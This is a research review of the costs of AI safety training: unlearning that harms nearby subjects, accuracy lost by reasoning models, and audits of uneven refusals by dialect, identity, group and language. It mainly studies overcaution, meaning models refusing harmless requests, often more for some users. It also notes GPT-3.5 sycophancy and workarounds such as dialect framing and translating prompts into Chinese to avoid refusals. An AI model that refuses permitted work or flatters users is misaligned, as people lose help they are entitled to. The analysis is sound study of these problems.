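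ICCU does not change the model's weights. It sorts the prompts to be forgotten into clusters, has a language model write a refusal rule for each cluster, and checks new questions against the nearest rules. With Llama-3-8B, it refused 93% to 97% of the questions in each part of WMDP and 3.1% of those in MMLU. That 3.1% is about 430 questions, almost as many as in two average-sized subjects. In one version of ICCU, Llama's pooled accuracy stayed at 60.6% despite these refusals.

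The refusals probably cluster in certain subjects, since the rules describe biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When Pan and Wang switched on only the cybersecurity rules, the filter refused 3.0% of MMLU questions, or about 420. Unless computer security is an unusually large subject, these rules must also have blocked questions in other subjects. A breakdown by subject would show which subjects were affected.

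The damage also depends on how well researchers tune a method. RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU accuracy by 1 point in the original experiment and by 9 points in *Distinguishable Deletion*. In Pan and Wang's tests, which removed biology, cybersecurity and chemistry one after another, it lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 60.6% to 26.4%, close to the score from guessing every answer. Researchers promoting a rival method ran all these later tests. But *UnlearningSoup* gives a more general reason for such differences. Small changes in the settings can alter the results drastically, and finding good settings took up to seven training runs. Those settings often didn't work for another model or data set. A badly tuned run can damage performance on every subject, which a developer will avoid by picking the run with the best pooled score. But that run may still damage subjects close to the removed ones,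 and the developer could easily miss this.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Refusal training can also make a model worse at mathematics and science. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this loss in models that reason at length before they answer. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples.

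Huang and colleagues tried two data sets. In DirectRefusal, each harmful question comes with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. In SafeChain, the reasoning is long and comes from another model, DeepSeek-R1-70B. They then tested the model on AIME24 (30 competition problems), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

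| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on all three tests than it had before it learned to reason at length. SafeChain lowered the scores less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. Its 10-point loss on AIME24 amounts to only three problems.

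Two other reasoning models also lost accuracy on GPQA with both data sets. One of them, LIMO32B, fell from 49.5% to 41.4% with SafeChain but did not become safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it has no comparison model trained for just as long on 1,000 examples unrelated to safety. Five passes over any short, repetitive data might damage a model trained to reason at length.

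### Reducing the tax

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a similar idea. They suspected that the harm comes from training a model on reasoning and answers in someone else's style. So they asked the model itself to restate each piece of safety reasoning and each refusal in its own words. They discarded rewrites that ran on too long or commented on the task, used the original text in those cases, and then fine-tuned as before. These are the results for s1.1-7B with DirectRefusal:

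| Test | Before | Original examples | Rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 39.9% | 25.8% | 37.9% |
| MATH500 | 81.4% | 10.2% | 65.6% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 81.0% | 26.6% | 71.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 disciplines) | 28.7% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Safe responses, average of three tests | 38.3% | 99.5% | 96.3% |

On the 32-billion-parameter model, safety training with the original examples lowered average reasoning accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0%. With the rewritten examples, which teach the same refusals, accuracy was 60.1%, so most of the loss in this experiment came from how the examples were written. Rewriting also lowered the average safety score from 97.0% to 93.9%.

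The exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Xie and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 600 original examples in two experiments, and reported an accuracy of 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. The set-ups appear identical, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run.

In another test, they trained a small set of added weights on the rewritten examples instead of adjusting the whole model. Average reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the original model's 57.8%, and the safety score was 98.7%. This is good evidence that the trade-off between safety and reasoning is avoidable, at least on these tests. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rewriting, because the same training on the original examples left all three safety scores unchanged, as if the model had learned nothing from them.

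### Broad or concentrated

The safety tax also affects topics that look nothing like harmful requests, such as algebra. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH500 fell by 71 points. By contrast, the damage from RMU was concentrated in topics closely related to the removed material.

However, it isn't certain that the models had become worse at reasoning. Xie and colleagues found little overlap in wording between the models' answers to MATH500 problems before and after safety training. They attribute this to the trained models repeating safety phrases from the training data, such as "I should not answer this question". If so, some of the lost accuracy comes from the models refusing mathematics problems. The models did refuse too much elsewhere. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B answered only 49.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 100%. With only ten training examples, the figure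 still fell to 51.8%.

Training on R1-ACT, another safety data set, left the model at 4.3% on MMLU-Pro. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score roughly 10%. A score that far below chance usually means that a model isn't giving usable answers, perhaps because it refuses or runs out of space, so this result also points to something other than weaker reasoning.

It is also unclear which skills suffer most. Both teams trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, and in both teams' tests it then scored about 35% on GPQA. On MATH500, it scored 48.8% in Huang and colleagues' test and 74.4% in Xie and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues found the largest drop on MATH500, while Xie and colleagues found it on GSM8K, whose problems are much easier. Differences in how the teams ran the tests may explain some of this.

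These benchmarks also combine many subjects. MMLU-Pro covers 14 disciplines, but Xie and colleagues give one figure for all of them, so a reader can't tell whether biology or chemistry lost more than history. Averaging over benchmarks hides even more. With STAR-1, a third safety data set, rewriting raised the average by 3.4 points while accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 11.0% to 7.6%.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety tax as the fall in a model's average reward on reasoning prompts, or zero if the average doesn't fall. A model that got much worse at chemistry and slightly better at everything else could therefore have no safety tax under this definition.

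Their method for removing the tax has the same limitation. At each training step, it computes a gradient $g_s$ from safety examples and another, $g_r$, from a mix of mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it replaces the safety gradient with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

This removes the part of the safety update that would, to first order, lower average reasoning performance. Sun and colleagues report better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. But $g_r$ is itself an average. If slice $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gradient $g_k$, the correction guarantees only that

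$$\sum_k w_k \,(g_k \cdot \tilde g_s) \ge 0$$

One term can be strongly negative as long as the others make up for it, so a single subject can still lose.

The way the method chooses reasoning examples may also make such a loss more likely. It builds $g_r$ from the examples that conflict least with the safety update, to keep as much of that update as possible. If the conflicts were mostly in chemistry, the method would tend to leave out the chemistry problems that most needed protection.

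## Audits that vary the speaker's dialect, the speaker's identity or the group named

Anyone can audit a finished model, which lets researchers cover many more models and groups of people than before-and-after experiments do. In the audits below, refusals depended heavily on what users said about themselves and on which group a prompt named, but little on whether the user wrote in African American English.

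### What matched prompts can show

Take $n$ pairs of matched prompts, each pair being versions $a$ and $b$ of the same request. Let $r_i(a)$ be 1 if the model refuses version $a$ of request $i$ and 0 if it answers. The gap in refusals is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r_i(a) - r_i(b)\big]$$

Suppose a model refuses 12 of 100 requests when they name one religion and 5 when the same requests name another. Both versions ask for the same thing, so the subject of the requests can't explain the 7-point gap.

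As the first section explained, an audit of a finished model can't show when in training such a gap arose. Refusals are a partial exception, because a purely pretrained model seldom declines anything. Later training therefore probably created most of any gap in refusals. That training may not have been safety training, since general chat training also teaches a model to ask for clarification, which some audits count as refusing. Refusals may also fall more on one group because of associations the model learned from the pretraining text.

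Auditors also need to distinguish how the user writes, who the user claims to be, and which group the request is about. A Black user may write in standard English, never mention race, and ask about Sikh temples. Auditors can infer little about one feature from evidence about another, and it is easy to change two at once by mistake.

### Dialect and stated identity in Gemma

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. They gave each model about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on race, gender, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and asked for a one-sentence response.

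They ran every sentence in six versions. In three, the user introduced himself as a sales executive and as a Black, White or Singaporean man. The other three had no introduction, and only the dialect of the instruction changed. The version in African American English began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and another used Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The Wikipedia text stayed in standard English in all six.

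Qwen never refused. These are Gemma's refusals, out of 2,201 sentences per version:

| Version | Soft refusals | Open refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no introduction | 95 (4.3%) | 5 |
| African American English, no introduction | 116 (5.3%) | 3 |
| Singlish, no introduction | 16 (0.7%) | 2 |
| "White" introduction | 440 (20.0%) | 15 |
| "Black" introduction | 630 (28.6%) | 7 |
| "Singaporean" introduction | 408 (18.5%) | 6 |

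Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak", because Gemma refused far less often when the user wrote in African American English than when he said he was Black. But those prompts differ both in dialect and in whether the user stated his identity. When he didn't state it, African American English drew 1 point more soft refusals than standard English, with a 95% interval of roughly ±1.3, so the dialect may have no effect. Singlish did reduce refusals, from 4.3% to 0.7%. However, the study used only one instruction line for each dialect, so something peculiar to that line could be responsible.

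The introduction mattered much more. Even introducing the user as White raised soft refusals by nearly 16 points, so most of the increase isn't a penalty for belonging to a minority. No version mentioned only the job, so it is unclear whether race, sex or occupation caused the increase. Gemma may just have become more talkative with a user who introduced himself. For example, it ended one answer to the Black user by wishing him luck with his sales work.

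Changing one word, "White" to "Black", added 8.6 points, with an interval of about ±2.5. This effect is large and the best isolated in the study. It doesn't extend to Qwen. It also doesn't extend to every minority, since the Singaporean introduction drew slightly fewer soft refusals than the White one.

### Soft refusals as a hidden disparity

Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were open, and the rest were soft. Gemma refused the White user 455 times and the Black user 637 times, but just 15 and 7 of those refusals, respectively, were open. An auditor who searched only for phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request" would have missed the soft refusals and might have concluded that Gemma treated the Black user slightly better.

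Haq and Saldías found the soft refusals by reading 250 sample replies and adding phrases such as "please provide" to their search list. Two people then checked 504 replies and found no false alarms and at most three missed refusals. A list drawn from these sample replies may still fail on another model that uses different phrasing.

These replies may not be refusals, since Gemma had received an unfinished sentence and typically asked for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías respond that real confusion would be equally common in every version. Their argument supports calling the gap unequal treatment, because the Black user more often got no answer to the same request. It gives less support to their claim that "safety filters" are to blame, because ordinary chat training also encourages models to ask for clarification.

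They also point out that many chatbots remember facts about their users. Someone who once mentioned being Black might get more stalled replies in later conversations without knowing why, although the study didn't test a memory feature.

When the models did answer, the differences were tiny. The Black introduction lowered the similarity between the answer and the original Wikipedia text by 0.008 compared with the White one, on a measure that averaged about 0.88. With nearly 25,000 answers, this difference is statistically significant, but a reader would be unlikely to notice it.

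### Dialect in a text that the model judges

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested dialect in text written by people other than the user. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version of the same message. It asked three models to score the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

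Llama-3.1-8B refused to score 42% of the tweets in African American English and 39% of those in standard English. This 3-point gap is about the size of the margin of error if each tweet counts once. The other two models, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model, almost never refused. When both versions of a tweet appeared in the same prompt, Llama refused 11% of the pairs.

The high refusal rates aren't evidence of false refusal either, because Llama's refusals usually referred to rules against profiling or judging individuals. That is a reasonable objection to rating a stranger's stupidity from one tweet.

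Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama to give each tweet in African American English the scores it had given the standard English version. Refusals fell to 5.5% for African American English and 2.9% for standard English. This may be just because the training answers consisted of scores, which taught Llama to answer this task with numbers. The gap between the dialects narrowed only from 3 percentage points to 2.6, and it grew in relative terms, because Llama now refused tweets in African American English nearly twice as often as those in standard English.

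The models' ratings differed by dialect much more than their refusals did. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the two versions side by side, it gave the standard English tweets an average of 2.5 for sophistication and the African American English ones 1.6. For stupidity, the averages were 2.0 and 2.8. Even when the models rated each tweet separately, all three rated the standard English versions as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired differences. A model can therefore refuse two dialects equally often and still treat one much worse. The study does not connect this prejudice to safety training, however, and it may come from the pretraining text.

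### Why the older dialect results look different

These gaps in refusal are small, even though detoxification and toxicity classifiers harmed African American English in the older experiments. Those results might lead a reader to expect today's chat models to refuse speakers of the dialect more often too.

One reason they might not is that Xu and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 predicted and continued text in the dialect, not how often it refused. A chat model with the same weakness could still answer every question, but less well. The trait scores show that a model can still treat speakers unequally even when it doesn't refuse them unequally.

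The amount of dialect also differed. GPT-2 continued tweets written in African American English, whereas Gemma's prompt had one line of it before a standard English sentence. A language model drafted that line and the researchers edited it against linguistic descriptions of the dialect, so it did not come from a native speaker.

The safety methods have changed as well. GPT-2's detoxifiers relied on toxicity labels from crowdworkers, who tended to mark the dialect itself as offensive. A chat model's refusals probably depend more on what the user asks for.

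Neither of the newer audits used harmless questions that sound risky and are written entirely in natural dialect, which are the prompts most likely to expose a problem. The two audits can't show whether the harm to dialect has disappeared from chat models or now shows up in the quality of answers.

### User background in older chat models

Two studies from 2024 tested whether a user's background changes what a chatbot will do. Both concern models that are now several generations old.

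Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, had ChatGPT write five short biographies for each of many groups. They started each conversation with GPT-3.5 with one of these biographies, then made a sensitive request. They kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some but not all of 22 trial personas, so the refusal rates describe borderline requests rather than everyday use.

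Politics had the largest effect of any feature in these audits:

| Request | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44% refused | 76% refused |
| Left-leaning | 68% refused | 40% refused |

GPT-3.5 was more willing to argue for a position the user probably already held. Li and colleagues call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's views.

GPT-3.5 also appeared to guess a user's politics from other details. To measure this, Li and colleagues listed a persona's refusal rates across all the requests as a vector $r_q$. They compared it with the average vectors for conservative and liberal personas, $\bar r_{\text{con}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{lib}}$. For a group $Q$, the score is

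$$\text{conservatism}(Q) = \operatorname*{mean}_{q \in Q}\big[\rho(r_q, \bar r_{\text{con}}) - \rho(r_q, \bar r_{\text{lib}})\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two vectors. A higher score means that GPT-3.5 refused the group's requests in a pattern closer to the one it used for conservatives. By this measure it treated the oldest personas as the most conservative of three age groups, and White personas as the most conservative of four ethnic groups. Even support for an American football team had an effect. The scores of teams' fans correlated at 0.42 with the actual politics of each team's supporters.

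GPT-3.5 also refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups, when they asked for illegal or otherwise restricted information. These results are less reliable than the political ones. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, refusal rates for restricted information could differ significantly between the sets, while the political results passed the same check. Each group had only five biographies, so the gap between women and men may come from incidental details in them.

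In the other study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. According to Haq and Saldías, all three models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. The models also withheld information from these users more often and were more likely to sound condescending.

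The study doesn't show what caused the loss of accuracy. A model trained without any safety data might also give worse answers to someone described as "very uneducated" if it had learned to match its answers to the person asking.

The Gemma experiment partly retests this work. It supports the broader idea that a stated identity can lead to refusals, but only in one of two models. It held the user's occupation constant and didn't vary education or fluency, so it neither confirms nor weakens those findings.

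### Harmless statements about a group

Most people never tell a chatbot their race or religion, but many ask about a group or mention one. Al Hasan and Biswas examined this in their audit of open-weight models, using ToxiGen, a collection of roughly 251,000 machine-written statements about 13 groups. Half of the statements are toxic.

A raw comparison between groups can mislead if one group has a larger share of toxic statements, because models refuse those more often. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculated each group's refusal rate as if it had the same mix as the whole benchmark:

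$$P_{\text{adj}}(\text{refusal} \mid c) = \sum_{t} P(\text{refusal} \mid c, t)\,P(t)$$

Here $c$ is the group, $t$ is either "harmless" or "toxic", and $P(t)$ is the share of that type in the benchmark. The toxicity-adjusted refusal gap, $\Delta$, is the observed rate minus the adjusted rate. In this invented example, half of the benchmark is toxic:

| | Harmless refused | Toxic refused | Share toxic | Observed | Adjusted | $\Delta$ |
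|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 35% | +5 |
| Group B | 20% | 70% | 50% | 45% | 45% | 0 |

The model treats Group B more harshly on both types of statement, yet Group B's gap is zero. So $\Delta$ measures only how far the mix of statements distorted the raw rate. It doesn't measure the bias that remains after the adjustment, although one of the paper's captions describes it that way.

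The gaps that Al Hasan and Biswas list for each group run from −0.96 to +1.16 points, with both extremes in Llama-3-8B. They also mention a gap of 2.16 points for another model, Teuken, but none of the figures they list for it exceeds 0.88. Distortions of about a point are too small for an uneven mix of toxic statements to explain large differences between groups in this benchmark.

The differences in treatment are visible from the harmless statements alone, which need no adjustment. As noted in the first section, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless statements about Jewish people, compared with 11.5% of those about Latinos and 8.6% overall. The margin of error on the 16.3% is less than a percentage point, because the data included nearly 10,000 harmless statements about Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused a message whose writer said only that Judaism was his heritage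 and that he was proud to be Jewish.

A rate almost twice the average is a large effect, but it depends on the model. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 3.3% of harmless statements overall, and Mistral-7B refused 1.3%. Each group also has its own set of statements, so the ones about Jewish people may touch on more sensitive matters than the others. Changing only the group's name in each statement would test that.

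Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well from toxic content, but their figures give this little support. Statements about mental disability had the highest rate of harmful replies in only one model, Airavata (9.0%), and the lowest in DeepSeek-R1-7B. For most of the models these rates are below 1%, and the choice of judge can affect them more than the choice of group. One judge model labeled Llama-3.1-8B's replies harmful for 0.11% of toxic statements, and another did so for 1.12%.

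### Harmful requests about a group

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a request for a piece arguing that some group doesn't deserve good jobs. They filled each template with 41 different groups in turn and tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the resulting prompts.

A model should refuse all of these requests, so uneven refusal rates leave some groups less protected from insults than others. All three models refused most often when the request targeted Jews or Muslims, and Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates for each model. The models refused less often when the request targeted Americans, Canadians, French people, Christians or Taoists.

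Khorramrouz and Levy report mainly whether these differences are statistically significant, which nearly all of them are. Significance depends on the number of prompts as well as on the size of the effect, but their chi-square statistics, $\chi^2$, can be converted into a measure of size called Cramér's V. With three kinds of response (full refusal, partial refusal and compliance) and $n$ prompts, it is

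$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{2n}}$$

V ranges from 0, when the group named makes no difference to the response, to 1, when it completely determines the response. The gender test used 4,000 prompts, made by combining five gender groups with 800 templates. V for gender was 0.33 in Llama, a substantial effect, and 0.04 in GPT-4o, which is indistinguishable from chance. The nationality named did affect GPT-4o's responses, with a V of 0.17.

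The study also contains something close to a before-and-after experiment. Khorramrouz and Levy ran Gemini on the same prompts with Google's adjustable safety filter off, and again with it set to block content that was very likely to be unsafe. They found that the overall mix of responses barely changed. Yet the chi-square statistics, which measure how much the response depended on the group named, roughly doubled:

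| Groups compared | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Genders | 293 | 622 |
| Nationalities | 839 | 1,615 |
| Religions | 317 | 701 |
| Sexual orientations | 81 | 207 |

If this result can be replicated, the filter made Gemini's protection more uneven while barely changing the average. The test needs repeating because the researchers ran each version only once and had Gemini classify its own less obvious replies. Automatic classification was also poor at distinguishing partial refusal from compliance.

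These correct refusals may be linked to the mistaken ones. Llama-3.1-70B was especially likely to refuse harmful requests about Jews, and the smaller Llama model was especially likely to refuse harmless statements about them. Refusal that spreads between similar prompts would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two models and two unrelated sets of prompts.

### Requests to rewrite hate speech

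A content moderator might ask a chatbot to restate an abusive post politely. A refusal is a mistake because the request itself isn't toxic. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave this task to nine models, using three English collections of hate speech and offensive posts. They also counted a reply as a refusal if it rewrote the post but added moral advice.

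Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, and much of that variation came from the choice of posts. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the posts in one collection and 32.5% in another.

To find out which targets set off refusals, Im and colleagues divided each category's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts. By Bayes' rule, if each post belongs to one category, this ratio equals

$$R_c = \frac{P(c \mid \text{refused})}{P(c)} = \frac{P(\text{refused} \mid c)}{P(\text{refused})}$$

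which is the refusal rate for category $c$ relative to the overall rate. Averaged over models and collections, it was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. A model that refused 10% of all posts would therefore refuse about 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender. The real calculation is rougher, because one post could belong to several categories.

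These effects are moderate, smaller than the differences between collections, and the target may not be their cause. The posts weren't matched, and in almost every model the refused posts had higher toxicity scores than average. The same ratios could appear if posts about nationality were more toxic. Adjusting for toxicity, as Al Hasan and Biswas did, or swapping the targets within fixed templates would separate the two explanations. Swear words seem to matter less, since only about a fifth of the refused posts in the collection with the highest refusal rates contained one.

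Im and colleagues also avoided most of these refusals by translating English posts into Chinese, having GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translating the results back. Refusals in one collection fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. The task and the targets stayed the same, so most of the refusals must have depended on the English wording, unless the translation softened the insults before GPT-4o mini saw them.

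## Audits across languages

Im and colleagues avoided most refusals by translating posts into Chinese, so whether a model answers a request can depend on its language. Speakers of low-resource languages might face more false refusals than English speakers, because safety training includes few examples in their languages of requests the model should still answer. Audits have found more false refusals in low-resource languages for some models and fewer for others, and some recent commercial models hardly ever refuse harmless questions in any language tested.

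Many multilingual safety tests contain only harmful requests, so they can't show whether users lost help they should have received. Models often protect less well against harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English, but the same model can also refuse more harmless requests in those languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 89.5% in English, and 39.8% of harmless prompts in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% in English.

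### More refusals in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues gave three open models the same 500 harmless prompts in 23 languages. The prompts were ordinary instructions, so alarming wording can't explain the refusals. Six of the languages counted as low-resource, each making up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. These are the shares of harmless prompts that each model refused, according to a judge model:

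| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Average of ten high-resource languages | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Swahili | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Khmer | 7.0% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Sinhala | 11.6% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Burmese | 8.4% | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Amharic | 5.4% | 14.4% | 7.0% |
| Yoruba | 39.8% | 30.4% | 9.8% |

The models tested by Aziz and colleagues refused harmless prompts at an average rate of 9.8% in the six low-resource languages, about nine times the 1.1% in the high-resource ones. The researchers describe refusal as low throughout, and the models did answer most of the prompts. Without Yoruba, the low-resource average is 6.5%. In Swahili, two of the three models refused about as rarely as in English.

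*HealMed* (2026) found a much smaller difference in the same direction on medical questions. The benchmark covers nine languages, and two medical experts fluent in English and the target language reviewed every translation. The study collected 400 written answers per language from each of four commercial models and counted an answer as a refusal only if the model openly declined and gave no useful information.

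GPT-4o refused no questions in English, six in Swahili (1.5%) and eight in Zulu (2.0%). It refused only two of the 2,800 questions in the seven languages other than Swahili and Zulu, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The newer GPT-5.4 refused two of 3,600 questions, neither in Swahili or Zulu. OpenAI's o4-mini refused one, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The newer models tested therefore almost never refused openly, although the count would miss soft refusals.

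### More refusals in English

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) found the opposite pattern. They combined 50 unfinished sentences, such as "A [group] tends to...", with the names of social groups to make 4,900 prompts, which they then translated into Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English (3.4%) and none in Swahili. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

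Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues give refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". But each group had 50 sentences, so its refusal rate must be a multiple of 2%. The three figures match 30, 20 and 15 of the 169 refusals, so they are probably each group's share of all refusals. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 English prompts about a Black person, or 60%, and its refusals were much more concentrated than the published rate suggests.

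Zhang and colleagues think that English wording triggers these refusals, which is plausible. A failure to understand Swahili is a weaker explanation, because GPT-5.2 completed the Swahili sentences and produced stereotypes about as often as in English (44.8% and 43.4%). The refusals may not all have been mistakes. The prompts are neutral in tone, but "A Black person tends to..." invites a generalisation about race, which a model could reasonably decline to make.

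Llama 2 also refused more often in English on MORBench, Pan and colleagues' set of 8,400 harmless but risky-sounding prompts in seven languages. The 7-billion-parameter version refused 61% of the English prompts, 16% of the Japanese, 8% of the French, 6% of the Chinese and 1% of the Italian. The pattern varies by model. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 refused more often in Chinese, at about 17%, than in English, at about 9%.

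MORBench can't show how models treat low-resource languages, because it includes none. Its prompts also differ between languages, because Pan and colleagues had a model write them separately in each one. They then picked the 100 per topic whose internal representations looked most likely to trigger a refusal. The model produced fewer usable candidates in Chinese and Japanese. Choosing the top 100 from a smaller pool tends to give less extreme prompts, which could partly explain the lower refusal rates in those languages.

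### No consistent order

Scarce training data is probably not the main cause of false refusals, because the languages that do badly differ widely from model to model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested models on harmless prompts that differ only slightly from harmful ones. A Llama model refused 25.0% of them in Amharic but only 4.7% in Armenian and 4.8% in Dutch. Olmo, another open model, refused 6.5% in Amharic and 47.9% in Czech.

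The researchers then gave Llama further safety training in many languages. False refusals fell to zero in Amharic and from 22.0% to 4.9% in Basque, which the training left out. More safety training therefore doesn't have to cause more false refusals in low-resource languages.

Refusal rates vary just as much between languages with plenty of data. In the hate-speech rewriting task, Im and colleagues found that models refused Spanish posts most often, with a rate over 40% for Gemma 2 9B, and Chinese posts least often, with rates as low as 0.44% for GPT-4o mini. Each language had its own set of posts, so differences between the posts may explain some of this variation.

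Two studies of African languages found very different overall rates of refusal on harmless prompts. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English and ten African languages (Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu), using prompts set in African countries and labelled safe or unsafe by native speakers. Refusal rates on the safe prompts were generally low. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, averaged across English and six African languages.

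The difference probably comes from the choice of prompts. One safe AfriGuard prompt asks how to register a charity in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and does not sound dangerous. *TukaBench* suggests that its models may have reacted to individual words that sounded unsafe. It found a clearer difference between languages in off-target or incoherent answers, which were more common in the African languages than in English.

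AfriGuard also provides some unplanned evidence about safety filters. Azime and colleagues tried using Claude Fable 5 to judge other models' answers, but some judgments failed or were blocked, even after up to three retries. This happened with 12 of 350 safe prompts in English (3.4%) and 40 of 370 in African languages (10.8%), a gap of 7.4 percentage points with a margin of error of about ±3.7. Two other judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, had no such failures on safe prompts. Judging an answer is a different task from answering a user, and the answers themselves may have triggered some of the blocks, so the result needs to be tested directly on ordinary users' requests.

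Among the smaller safety classifiers in the study, the Llama Guard models and WildGuard more often let harmful prompts through in African languages, while most of the others more often flagged safe ones. A Hausa speaker could therefore get very different results from two chatbots built on the same main model if their developers chose different classifiers.

### Errors introduced by translation

Most of these audits translate English prompts by machine. A bad translation can add or remove an alarming word, so a difference in refusals between languages may come from the translation instead of the model. For example, a literal translation of "kill a process" could turn a computing question into one about killing.

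Native speakers found repeated errors in Zhang and colleagues' Swahili prompts. The translation program had translated "mixed-race" word for word and invented a term for "Sikh". Such errors could obscure which group a prompt refers to and so prevent a refusal. They are unlikely to explain a fall from 169 refusals to zero, but they make the comparison less exact.

Even good translations can shift a score. HealMed's experts rated the original machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Replacing them with the experts' corrections still changed measured accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points in Zulu, 4.9 in Thai and 3.8 in Swahili, after adjusting for changes in English. The scores rose on some sets of questions and fell on others. These shifts are larger than the 2-point difference in GPT-4o's refusals between English and Zulu, although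 accuracy and refusal may not be equally sensitive to wording.

Aziz and colleagues checked their prompts by translating them back into English and measuring how similar the results were to the originals. Harmless prompts scored 93.2 out of 100 in Yoruba and 91.5 in Khmer, yet the models refused far more of the Yoruba ones. Poor translation of the basic meaning therefore doesn't explain why Yoruba stands out. But the check can't detect unnatural phrasing, because a clumsy sentence may still translate back accurately.

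### Refusal detectors and judges

A program that searches for English refusal phrases will miss a refusal in another language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) notes that OR-Bench's detector works only in English. For French and German, the researchers built new lists from refusal phrases that models used in those languages, because translated English phrases might not match them.

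Trained detectors can fail too. Azime and colleagues found that an existing multilingual detector not trained on African languages scored below 70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed refusals and false alarms. Their own detector scored above 90. However, it reads the prompt as well as the answer, and in its training data every safe prompt came with a helpful answer and every unsafe one with a refusal. It could have learned to recognise safe prompts instead of refusals. Such a detector would score well on similar data but miss refusals of safe prompts, so the low refusal rates reported for AfriGuard's safe prompts may be underestimates.

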